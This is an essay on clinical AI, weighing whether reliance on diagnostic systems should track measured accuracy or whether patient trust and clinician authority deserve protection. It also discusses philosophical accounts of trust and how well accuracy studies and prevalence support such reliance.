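# Should trust in clinical AI follow measured accuracy, or be protected as a value?

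## The question and the two answers to it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to make, or help make, a diagnosis or treatment decision for a patient. In machine learning, developers run a program on many past examples and adjust its internal settings until its outputs match the known answers well enough, rather than writing the medical rules themselves.

The most familiar diagnostic systems take an image, such as a skin photograph, an X-ray or a retinal scan, and return a label or a probability. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, cite a system that read retinal scans with an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the same study. The differences shrank considerably when clinicians could also see the patients' histories and notes.

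Conversational systems are newer. A doctor or patient types in symptoms, test results and medical history, and a language model, the sort of program behind ChatGPT, suggests possible diagnoses or a plan and answers follow-up questions. Some of these systems are "agentic", meaning they can use outside tools before answering. Conversational systems are harder to score than image readers because a paragraph of advice can be partly right.

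Far fewer US doctors use AI for diagnosis than have AI tools in their practice. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on use said they had at least one AI tool in their practice. (The 81% in the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) The most common uses were summarising research and writing documents. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

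Clinical AI systems vary widely in how much of the decision they leave to a clinician. A decision-support system advises a clinician, who then decides, while an autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. Bjerring and Busch mention an early example from 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a device that screens for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) with no clinician interpreting the result.

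The official labels do not quite match this distinction. The AMA also maintains the billing codes US doctors use, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software points to relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the doctor, augmentative software adds something like a risk score, and autonomous software reaches its own conclusion. But at the lowest level of the autonomous class, a physician still has to accept or reject each recommendation, which makes the software decision support on the definition just given. At the next level, the software goes ahead unless somebody stops it in time. At the top level, it starts managing the patient by itself, and a physician reviews how well it is doing.

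A single product can also act alone in some cases and need a clinician in others. DERM is a program that assesses smartphone photographs of suspicious skin lesions, taken through a magnifying lens, for England's National Health Service (NHS). According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a patient whose lesion DERM labels benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway, while a label of cancer or pre-cancer sends the case to a dermatologist, so DERM cannot send anyone for surgery by itself. NHS England suggests that new sites consider starting with a clinician checking the program's output and move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run it. For patients with black or brown skin, it wants the check to stay for the whole three-year trial period, because the program has processed fewer such cases.

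Two measures of accuracy matter for any such system. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. A single "percent right" figure doesn't show the difference. Only 6% of urgent skin-cancer referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer, according to a notice from the health-information body PIF, *AI skin cancer system conditionally recommended for use in the NHS*. A program that labelled all of those lesions harmless would be right 94% of the time and would miss every cancer. Developers can also accept a lower score on one measure to raise the other. When a lesion has features of several types, DERM gives it the most severe of the candidate labels, according to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS. A rule like that should catch more cancers but also cause more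 false alarms.

### A mole and two verdicts

Suppose a dermatologist judges a patient's mole harmless, but an AI system labels it cancerous. On moles like this one, counting both cancerous and harmless ones, the dermatologist is right about 80% of the time and the system about 90%. Somebody has to decide whether the patient goes home or has the mole removed.

The numbers are invented, and they favour the machine more than the evidence on DERM does. According to NHS England's summary, NICE's assessment found DERM roughly as accurate as a dermatologist. In this case, many doctors would remove the mole on any serious hint of cancer, because a missed melanoma is so much worse than a small scar, and they could do so without deciding whose judgement deserved more weight. They cannot avoid that decision if the verdicts are swapped, so that the dermatologist suspects cancer and the more accurate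 system labels the mole harmless.

### The two views

The tracking view holds that reliance on any source, human or machine, should follow the evidence of its accuracy, and that rules on who decides should follow that evidence too. Bjerring and Busch give the basic reasoning, though it is only half of their argument. A family doctor who is unsure how to read a brain scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and is right more often. If a system outperforms the specialist in both respects, she should likewise bring her verdict into line with its output. Bjerring and Busch hold this only "everything being equal", and they also argue that this duty to defer conflicts with the patient's share in the decision.

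The most demanding form of deference requires a doctor to replace her own reasons with the system's output. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls this AI Preemptionism and sets out its main support, the track-record argument that if a source reliably does better than you, mixing your own opinion into its verdict risks making the result worse. But Lange rejects the position because AI systems are opaque and their success may lead users to assume that the software has already taken account of whatever they know.

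His alternative treats the system's output as one strong reason among others. The user defers by default, but holds back or reconsiders if the question lies outside the domain in which the system proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Whether a dermatologist who is 80% accurate is "comparably reliable" to a system that is 90% accurate is open to question, and the answer affects how often she may overrule it. This is the strongest form of the tracking view because it asks for calibrated reliance, which means relying on a source more where it is likely to be right and less where it is likely to be wrong. The dermatologist may overrule the system because she knows that the patient burned that patch of skin last week, but not merely because she is the doctor.

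Some deny that accuracy can make a clinical AI an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose judgement on a question gives others reason to adopt it in place of their own. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, trace a doctor's authority to the scientific method behind medical practice and argue that medical AI uses a different method. Someone who thinks trust should follow accuracy can answer that a patient with melanoma needs the right diagnosis, whichever method produced it. This is a good answer if the patient needs only a diagnosis.

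The protection view holds that patient trust and the clinician's role as decision-maker have value beyond accuracy, and that a legal or ethical framework may protect them even if some accuracy is lost. The two views disagree about whether that loss is acceptable. Someone who wants doctors in charge because they believe doctors make fewer mistakes still holds the tracking view. A defender of the protection view can accept that the machine is better at diagnosis and still want the doctor to decide.

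Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, gives two reasons to care about trust. The first is practical, since patients who trust their doctor are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. A defender of the tracking view can value most of these benefits too, because a patient who hides a symptom is likely to get a worse diagnosis. The second reason is harder to fit into that view. A sick person is vulnerable and has to depend on someone else, and Hatherley thinks this gives the relationship its worth and the doctor a duty to use her power to serve the patient. If he is right that people can rely on software but cannot trust it in the full sense, no gain in accuracy can replace that relationship.

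The strongest form of the protection view is not absolute. In a statement adopted in Porto, the World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), which brings together national doctors' associations, reaffirmed "physician-led care" but accepted that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks under human accountability. The view also has to limit how much accuracy it would give up. If the system were right about 99% of moles and the dermatologist about 55%, it would be hard to ask patients to accept the extra errors for the sake of her role. A defender of the view therefore needs to say how large a loss of accuracy is too large.

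Public statements often leave it unclear which view the speaker holds. When the AMA adopted new policies on physician oversight in June 2026, its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (*Physicians Practice*, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). "Cannot" could mean that the software isn't good enough, which trials of accuracy can test, or that it must not replace physician judgment however good it gets, which no such trial can settle.

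If the system scored only 70% on the moles, the two views would agree that the dermatologist's verdict should count. On the tracking view it should count because she is more accurate than the system, and on the protection view it should count anyway. Leaving the decision with her would lose no accuracy. The same would be true if both scored 80%, when the tracking view gives no reason to prefer either. Her role leads to extra errors only when the system is more accurate. If the system scored 90%, a clinic that always followed it would get about ten moles in a hundred wrong, while a clinic that always followed her unaided judgement would get about twenty wrong. A defender of the protection view has to justify those ten extra errors. Evidence that machines make mistakes, however alarming, therefore does little to decide between the two views, because they agree in cases where the machine is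 worse.

### The patient, the clinician and the law

The question can be about what the clinician should do when she and the system disagree, what the law should require, or what attitude the patient should take. People tend to answer one of these and apply the answer to the others.

The clinician's problem has the largest literature. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, sort the proposals into deferring to the system, overruling it, and asking another doctor. They discuss a case similar to the mole case, from a 2020 paper by Grote and Berens, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought it was reasonable to defer to the algorithm because it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

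Pozzi and colleagues think that none of the three proposals works as a general rule, and their own example shows why. A 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung has a history of bleeding and is afraid of it. A hypothetical system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor recommends close monitoring and no drugs. Part of the disagreement is about which risk the patient should take, and nothing can settle that the way a laboratory can settle whether a mole was cancerous. The mole is therefore an easy case for the tracking view, and conclusions about moles may not apply to treatment.

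Two 2026 studies examined how clinicians currently trust AI, which is a separate question from how they should. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, physicians ranked the outputs of AI systems by how willing they would be to rely on them. For a non-agentic version of o3, an OpenAI language model from 2025, they gave the top rank to a wrong answer in 67 cases and a lower rank to a correct one in 37. Rank is an imperfect measure of trust, since a doctor may rank one correct answer below another, but that does not explain the 67 cases in which a wrong answer came first. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians. Three quarters would trust AI for a stable patient, and 44% for a critically ill one. This drop would be good calibration if the software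 is less accurate for critically ill patients, but otherwise it would just be nervousness. The survey cannot be used to determine which, because the scenarios were hypothetical and involved no working system whose accuracy the researchers could check.

Legislators face a different problem, because they write one rule for thousands of clinicians, some with accuracy well above 80% and some below it. Many guidelines require that clinicians be able to override the system. Such a rule lets the dermatologist overrule the 90% system but, as Pozzi and colleagues complain, leaves open when she should. The law could give her the final say, meaning the power to accept, change or reject the output before it affects the patient, and she could still follow the system every time. A person can therefore consistently hold the protection view about the law and the tracking view about how a good doctor uses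 that power.

Whether the relationship between patient and professional is valuable and whether regulation should protect it are separate questions, but the move from one to the other is easy to miss. In a statement to the World Health Assembly, the WMA and other health professions said that AI must support that relationship and not replace it, then went straight on to what regulatory frameworks must ensure. They may be right about regulation, but they need a separate argument for it, because a relationship can be valuable even if legislation is not a good way to protect it.

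The patient's question is the least visible of the three, partly because doctors often don't know what their patients consult. In the AMA's survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, and 8% said that most of their patients told them so. Hatherley argues that if AI systems outperform doctors, doctors will have a duty to defer to them. Authority would then pass from the doctor to the machine, and the patient, who can rely on a machine but not trust it, would lose a relationship of trust. The last step is open to doubt. A patient whose dermatologist changes her mind after seeing the system's output may still trust the dermatologist, and may even trust her more for it. According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), physicians have to judge whether to trust the system, and patients have to judge whether to trust their physicians' reliance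 on it.

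## Trust and reliance

People don't mean quite the same thing when they say they trust their car's brakes and when they say they trust their sister. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as it has before. Trust, on the richer accounts, is reliance that also credits the trusted party with goodwill or a commitment, so that failure can be a betrayal. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) argue that a colleague who lets someone down has betrayed them, whereas a bridge that collapses has only failed.

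Hatherley's claim that patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it depends on the distinction between trust and reliance, as does much of the dispute between the tracking and protection views. The tracking view is about which source to rely on, and it covers trust as well if trust is just a warmer name for reliance. But if trust includes something more, a patient could rely on the most accurate source available and still lack it.

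### The burglar and the GP

Hatherley distinguishes trust from reliance with two cases. In the first, a thief called Stan plans to burgle Jane's house. Every Monday for the past month, he has watched her leave at 9 a.m. and return at 7 p.m., and he is relying on her to do the same next Monday. In the second, Brendan has a painful chronic illness, which his family doctor, Dr Smith, has helped him manage for 15 years. The pain has recently become much worse, so he makes an appointment, confident that she can relieve it somehow.

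Both men depend on what another person will do, and both can judge from that person's past behaviour. Yet it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane. He would have no complaint against her if she stayed at home with a cold and his plan failed, whereas Brendan would have a serious complaint if Dr Smith couldn't be bothered to look into the new pain.

The cases make it plausible that trust requires more than reliance. They are less useful for identifying what else it requires, because they differ in several ways at once. Jane doesn't know that Stan is relying on her, he has watched her for a month rather than 15 years, and he means her harm. Hatherley draws on four philosophical accounts of what trust requires beyond reliance.

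For Annette Baier, to trust someone is to rely on her goodwill towards you, rather than on her dependable habits, which are all Stan has to go on. Baier also doesn't count it as trust to rely on a person's fear or anger, or on motives that have nothing to do with you. If Brendan counted on Dr Smith only because he knew she was terrified of being sued, he would be relying on her, perhaps safely, without trusting her.

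According to Russell Hardin, Brendan trusts Dr Smith if he believes that she takes his interests into account because they are his, so that her own interests "encapsulate" them. Hardin requires less warmth than Baier does. In his sense, Brendan could trust a doctor who looks after him because she values keeping him as a patient, though Baier probably would not call that goodwill. Hardin wrote that he would not, in the usual sense, trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily.

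Karen Jones describes trust as an attitude of optimism about the other person's goodwill, together with a confident expectation that, when the need arises, she will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". Jane cannot be moved in this way because she does not know that anybody is counting on her.

On the last account, which Hatherley takes from Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen, relying on someone means predicting that she will do something, and trusting her means judging that she ought to. Hatherley adds that trust obliges the trusted person to do it, or at least to make a genuine attempt. He allows exceptions. A patient would be mistaken to ask a dermatologist friend to take out his wisdom teeth, since she has no skill at it and wouldn't welcome the request.

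### Hatherley's argument

The argument has seven steps. Steps 4 and 7 are conclusions, and the others are premises.

1. Trusting someone takes more than relying on them. The trusted party must also have the right motive, such as goodwill, or be under an obligation.
2. An AI system has no motives.
3. An AI system cannot be under an obligation, because it makes no sense to blame it when it fails.
4. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.
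5. If AI systems come to outperform clinicians at their main tasks, clinicians will have a duty to defer to them, and authority over those decisions will pass to the systems.
6. When authority passes to the systems, patients will depend on them for what they used to trust clinicians to do.
7. So patients who come to depend on AI in place of clinicians may be left with a deficit of trust.

To support step 3, Hatherley imagines a system that misdiagnoses a patient who then dies. People would look to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, not the program. The main tasks in step 5 are diagnosis, prognosis and choosing a treatment. The physician Eric Cassell considered these three, along with finding the causes of illness, fundamental to a clinician's work. Step 7 is a cautious conclusion, since Hatherley says AI threatens relationships of trust, not that it must destroy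 them. He also thinks the European Union's "trustworthy AI" project rests on a misunderstanding, and that "reliable AI" would be a better name for it.

### Trust without goodwill

Most of Hatherley's critics dispute step 1, arguing that trust does not require the trusted thing to have a motive. Few of them think that current software has feelings about its users.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reply in *Trust does not need to be human* that we should not simply assume trust is a relation between humans. On their account, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control of whatever makes it reliable. A doctor might begin by comparing a program's output with her own reading. After enough cases, she knows roughly how often it is wrong and for which kinds of patients, and she stops checking. At that point she trusts it, whether or not it has any attitude towards her.

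This account describes a real attitude, but it gives a strange result for the burglar. Suppose Stan becomes so sure of Jane's Monday routine that he stops watching the house. He now relies on her without monitoring her, so on this account he trusts her, which Hatherley's cases were supposed to rule out. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that he does trust her in a thin sense. But then the two sides are using one word for two attitudes, and both can be right. A doctor can trust software in the thin sense, though not in the way that Brendan trusts Dr Smith.

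The thin account also leaves out whether the doctor had a good reason to stop checking. She may have stopped because the program had proved reliable, or because she was tired and the screen was pleasant to use. Someone who trusts an excellent program because she likes its screen will probably trust the next program with a nice screen, whether or not it is accurate.

Hanhart and Zohar accept the thin definition of trust as reliance with relaxed checking. They warn that courses that teach clinicians "calibrated trust" in an AI's output therefore encourage them to drop the checks that calibration needs, and they would rather teach calibrated reliance. On their analysis, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, begins when monitored reliance turns into trust. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising later work on explainable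 AI, similarly reports that doctors are not yet justified in ceasing to monitor a medical AI, even one that can explain its output, except perhaps in very simple uses.

Some writers distinguish two kinds of trust. *Trust in Medical AI*, which deals with diabetes apps, separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, but finds that both involve reliance, ethical principles and exposure to risk. Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, report a narrower proposal from the philosopher Alvarado. He argues that because AI systems produce information, the only trust that could suit them is "epistemic" trust, which people give to a source strictly for its capacity to inform them. He leaves open whether AI deserves even that. When AI assesses a mole, epistemic trust is very close to what the tracking view means by calibrated reliance. Both proposals avoid treating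 software as a person, but neither shows that a patient loses nothing if trust in AI replaces her trust in people.

### Trust as handing over a question

A more ambitious reply keeps the moral side of trust and extends it to software. On the discretionary account, a clinician trusts an AI system when she is willing to let it decide an important question because she believes that it will decide well and that it ought to. Discretion here means the authority to answer a question that no rule has already answered.

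*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) uses a chest X-ray program as a case. The program sorts images into normal and possibly abnormal, writes the reports on those it classes as normal with no radiologist following up, and sends the rest to a doctor. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, its sensitivity was 99.8% and its specificity 36.4%, so it hardly ever cleared an abnormal image but cleared only about a third of the normal ones. A clinic that uses the program gives it authority over one question, whether a doctor needs to look at an X-ray.

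The expectation that the program *ought* to do well comes from its function. A clinic that buys an X-ray program is entitled to expect it to catch disease, and if it doesn't, the people who offered it for that purpose have let the clinic down. Hatherley compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise, which he thinks nobody does in any familiar sense, however confident they are. But unlike the sun, the program has developers who designed it, advertised its accuracy and sold it to the clinic. A defender of the discretionary account can therefore agree with Hatherley that software cannot bear an obligation, and say that the obligation falls on the developers who invited the clinic's trust.

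Unlike the monitoring account, this one includes tests of whether the trust is sound. The clinician should know which question she is handing over to the system, whether there are good reasons to do so, whether she has access to those reasons, and whether the system's authority stays within proper limits. If a hospital used the X-ray program to rank its radiologists without telling them, it would break those limits, and the radiologists' trust in the program would be unsound even if every reading were correct.

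Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, mentions a simpler way to allow that machines can be trustworthy. On the philosopher Coeckelbergh's account, calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Mainz leaves open whether this reduces trust to reliability. The account also seems to confuse being trusted with deserving trust. *In AI We Trust* describes trustworthy agents as worthy of trust whether or not anyone trusts them, and on that description, believing in a bad program cannot make it trustworthy.

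### Whether trust creates obligations

Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations, even between people. In his example, a doctor and his patient are both Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. The patient will survive surgery only if he receives blood from his daughter. He refuses, and he trusts the doctor not to tell his wife, an atheist, that the transfusion was possible. The doctor welcomes this trust and says nothing, and the patient dies. Mainz accepts that the law may have required silence, but he finds it implausible that the doctor had a moral obligation to keep the secret.

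Many doctors would disagree with Mainz about this case, because they regard confidentiality as a moral duty too. But they would probably say the duty comes with the job, since a doctor also has to keep the secrets of a patient who distrusts her. So Mainz seems right that trust does not create the obligation by itself.

Hatherley can concede this without weakening his argument much. He needs only to claim that trusting someone involves judging that she ought to do something. A doctor can have that obligation before the patient walks in, but a program still can't have it.

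### The people behind the software

If a program has no motives, trust in it might rest on the motives of its makers. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. *Intentional machines* goes further and defends trust in medical AI by arguing that these systems carry intentions in technical form. On this view, a doctor deciding whether to trust a system can consider its intentions as well as its reliability and competence.

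It is normal to trust strangers through a product. A patient who swallows a pill trusts a pharmacist, a manufacturer and an inspector she will never meet. This kind of trust fits Jones's account less well, because Jones says the trusted person is moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. The people who built the X-ray program may care a great deal about patients in general, but unlike Dr Smith, they don't know that Brendan exists. He can trust them to have general goodwill and to be committed to doing the work properly, but not to respond to him in particular.

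Hanhart and Zohar would also trust the people and institutions around the software who can break a commitment and answer for it, such as the developer who chose the training data, the regulator who licensed the device and the hospital that bought it. They think clinicians should rely on the output for an individual patient rather than trust it, and should rely on it only as much as they can justify.

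Their example is a trainee eye doctor whose patient is 58 and has had diabetes for 15 years. IDx-DR, an autonomous retinal-screening device that the US regulator approved in 2018, has returned a negative result for this patient. The hospital has bought the device, and a published trial found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. But the patient's retinal photograph is close to the lowest image quality on which researchers validated the device, and the trial deliberately included more people with disease than an ordinary clinic would see. The trainee has good reason to trust the institutions but still doesn't know whether to rely on this result.

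Hanhart and Zohar go too far when they say that such grounds, even taken together, do not justify relying on an individual output. A good record on similar patients is a reason to rely on the result, just as it is for a blood test. The trainee doesn't know whether her patient is similar enough, and she can't learn that from the regulator's approval. Hanhart and Zohar leave open Hatherley's stronger claim that nobody can ever trust such a system.

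### Whether patients would lose anything

Hatherley argues that nobody can trust AI in the full sense. Mainz responds with what he calls a "so what" objection. He thinks that even if Hatherley is right, people care mostly about whether an algorithm is accurate and consistent. He compares complaining that AI isn't trustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't return its owner's love.

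Patients now have a relationship with a clinician who can care about them, and Hatherley fears that software will replace that clinician. Defending the machine itself does not answer this concern. People don't generally mind that a car cannot love them, but they might mind if it replaced someone who did.

The argument therefore depends mainly on steps 5 and 6, where authority passes to the machine and the patient's trust is supposed to go with it. Hatherley says that if AI becomes another instrument like a stethoscope, the effect on trust will probably be minimal, because patients will still trust the doctor who interprets it. He expects more disruption than that. Even people who think doctors will keep their jobs because software lacks empathy often accept that doctors will lose some of their central roles. But a patient may still trust a dermatologist who changes her mind after seeing a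 system's output, so step 6 needs a reason to think that this trust would fade or be worth less than the old kind.

Distinguishing kinds of trust helps show which might be lost. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* uses Stephen Holland and David Stocks's distinction between reliance, specific trust and general trust in medicine. Patients rely on doctors to apply professional standards, much as they rely on a hospital's procedures. Specific trust is a patient's belief that a doctor will consider their particular needs, especially when the right treatment is uncertain. General trust is an unconditional sense of safety that usually arises when someone is deeply vulnerable.

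If a program takes over reading Brendan's scans, he no longer relies on Dr Smith for that. He can still have specific trust that she will consider how a stronger painkiller would affect his working day. Step 6 is more plausible if software also chooses the treatment, as Hatherley expects it to, because that is the decision in which Brendan most needs someone to consider him in particular.

The available evidence from patients suggests that their trust in clinical AI currently depends on their trust in clinicians. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, researchers interviewed patients at a hospital that used AI in diagnosis and found that good past experiences with health professionals were a precondition for trusting the AI. Asked to explain his confidence, one man cited his hernia operation, his new knee joint and his shoulder.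 A successful knee operation is some evidence that hospitals employ capable people, who may also be capable of choosing software, but someone who thinks trust should follow measured accuracy would want more direct evidence about the algorithm.

Cano Abadía and Goisauf also describe a survey of men having prostate MRI scans. The men were very willing to accept AI working with a radiologist, but less willing to accept it working alone, and then only if it clearly outperformed clinicians. They held hospitals responsible first, radiologists next and developers last. Neither study tests Hatherley's prediction directly, because he worries about what happens after clinicians lose their authority, and these patients still had clinicians looking after them.

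### Reliance backed by rules

In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) base a policy proposal on this distinction. They want governments and companies to stop trying to increase public trust in medical AI and instead make it something people can rely on, backed by enforced laws. Trusting someone makes a person vulnerable if the other party lacks goodwill, and they see little evidence that the technology companies moving into healthcare have earned that trust.

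Kerasidou and colleagues discuss care.data, a plan in England to reuse GP records for research and other purposes, which met strong opposition in 2013. People objected to the growing role of private companies and the loss of privacy, and the plan eventually collapsed. Policymakers often cite it as a lesson in what happens when the public loses trust. Kerasidou and colleagues respond that people had reasons for their distrust and that nobody took those reasons seriously. On this view, a publicity campaign would have been the wrong remedy even if it had worked, because it would have increased trust without making people any safer.

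The reliance they propose rests on contracts, regulation and penalties. A company keeps to the arrangement because it would otherwise lose money. This motive is close to the fear that Baier excluded from trust. With a company, that may be an advantage, since patients don't have to find out whether the company is kind.

It is also much more than Stan has. He has no agreement with Jane and nobody to complain to if she stays at home. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of rare-disease diagnosis, discusses a similar notion that Graham, a writer on data sharing, calls confidence. Confidence is reliance with an assurance that comes from clear accountability and arrangements outsiders can check. According to the study, Graham never makes clear how this differs from plain reliance. One possible difference is that with confidence, somebody can punish the failure.

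Rules like these reduce the need for trust but do not remove it, since few patients can check whether a regulator is doing its job. Recent work has therefore shifted focus from the software to the institutions around it. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, ask when an institution does not deserve trust and how it might correct that.

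Starke and colleagues, a panel of 18 experts whose work began at a 2022 workshop in Lausanne, similarly recommend that institutions use these tools in a trustworthy way rather than try to increase trust. One reason is that marketing can raise trust without improving anything. They admit that their recruitment favoured people who already found trust in AI a useful idea, so their agreement that it is useful is weak evidence against Hatherley. No patients took part.

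### What remains between patient and doctor

If AI is only an object of reliance, it is plausible that trust in it should track its performance. Nobody wrongs a program by replacing it with a better one, and a patient who stayed with a less accurate program out of gratitude would have misunderstood what it is.

The rule fits doctors less well. Competence still matters, as the dermatologist and the wisdom teeth show, and a patient whose doctor is often wrong has a reason to find another. But a doctor's accuracy doesn't show whether she takes a patient's interests seriously for his sake. After 15 years, Brendan may owe Dr Smith things he could not owe a program, such as telling her that he has stopped taking his tablets. She owes him more than he owes her, because he is in pain and she has the power to help.

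What the doctor owes Brendan is less clear when a program is better than she is at diagnosis. If she overrules it out of pride, she puts her standing before his health and fails to show him goodwill. A doctor who cares about him might defer to the program for that reason, and he could trust her to do so. But she might owe him her own judgement, not just her choice of whose judgement to follow. None of the four accounts of trust settles whether deferring is enough.

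## What a measured accuracy establishes

On the tracking view, Dr Smith should rely on a program for diagnosis if it is better at it than she is. But she first needs evidence that it is better. A figure such as "90% accurate" describes how a program did on particular patients at a particular time, judged against answers that somebody treated as correct. Dr Smith needs to know how it will do on Brendan, and some ways of measuring accuracy provide much better evidence of that than others.

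### The ladder of evidence

The easiest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. Benchmarks are useful for comparing programs because every program faces the same cases, and one that does badly on them is unlikely to do well on a ward. A high score is harder to interpret, because whoever assembled the cases chose which patients to include and which facts to supply, whereas a doctor has to find out for herself what is relevant. The meaning of a score also depends on where the answers came from. If dermatologists labelled a set of moles by eye, for example, the test can measure only how far a program agrees with dermatologists. Showing that the program is better than they are would require biopsy results.

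*The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation complained in December 2025 that many AI evaluations don't make clear what they measured. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses an extreme example, a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original program had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing someone was a criminal based on their face. A program for detecting skin cancer could get a similarly impressive score by learning to recognize photographs from the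 clinic with most of the cancers, if that clinic used a different camera.

Retrospective studies use stored data from real patients whose outcomes the researchers already know. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later developed an interval cancer, which is one found between a clear screening result and the next screening. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and two radiologists checked whether it had located the cancer correctly.

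*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a similar study of 46 interval cancers, found that the program marked the cancer in 35% of cases and the wrong place in 24%. Researchers who looked only at the risk scores, without checking where the marks were, could have counted both as successes. Some cancers may also be impossible for anyone to detect on the screening images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at 119 Swiss cases and could find no abnormality in 69% of the images.

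Studies like these include only women who had cancer, so they cannot measure false alarms. They also cannot show whether a busy radiologist would have acted on the program's warning.

Prospective studies run the program on new patients as they arrive. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such trial, ScreenTrustCAD. Radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's score, and a high score could send an image to a consensus meeting even if they had not flagged it. This did better than the usual double reading. Such studies test the program with current equipment and real staff, and they can count false alarms. But because each woman gets only one course of care, they can't show whether she would have been healthier without the AI.

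Other prospective studies compare clinics or periods with and without AI. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cites two non-randomised studies in which cancer detection rose by 17% and 18%. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because clinics that adopt AI early may also have better scanners or keener staff.

A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide which patients get the AI. If enough patients take part, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a later difference between them is probably due to the AI. What the trial establishes still depends on whether the researchers count correct diagnoses or things patients care about for their own sake, such as deaths and unnecessary operations. A program that finds many tiny cancers that would never have caused symptoms will look more accurate, but it will lead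 to operations on people who would have been better off without them. A surgeon who removes a tumour never finds out whether it would have been harmless, and Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

### The same test in two clinics

Even if researchers have measured a test's accuracy perfectly, a doctor also needs to know how common the disease is among the people tested to judge how far to believe a result. Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people, of whom 60 (0.6%) have cancer, using a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The test correctly flags 54 of the 60 people with cancer and wrongly flags 497 (5%) of the 9,940 without it. Of the 551 people who test positive, only about 10% have cancer.

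Suppose a specialist clinic uses the same test on 10,000 patients, of whom 20% have cancer. The test finds 1,800 of the 2,000 cancers and raises 400 false alarms, so about 82% of the positive results are correct. If only 6% of the patients had cancer, as is the case for urgent skin referrals in the UK, about 53% of the positive results would be correct.

Negative results, by contrast, are more reliable in the screening programme, where about one in 1,600 people with a negative result has cancer, compared with one in 39 at the specialist clinic. A doctor who calibrates her reliance should therefore trust a positive result more at the specialist clinic and a negative one more in screening, although the test is the same in both.

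Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with physicians, nurse coordinators and patients about a program that predicts survival with an implanted heart pump. One physician said the question was "how much of it can you believe?" and so wanted to see predictive values rather than sensitivity or specificity.

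Prevalence can even change which of two sources is more accurate. In the screening programme, a doctor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% would make about 310 errors, counting both missed cancers and false alarms, and the test would make 503. In the specialist clinic, she would make 640 and the test 600. Anyone who wants to follow the more accurate source has to specify the setting and decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. In the screening programme, the test would catch six more cancers than she would, but it would also raise about 200 more false alarms.

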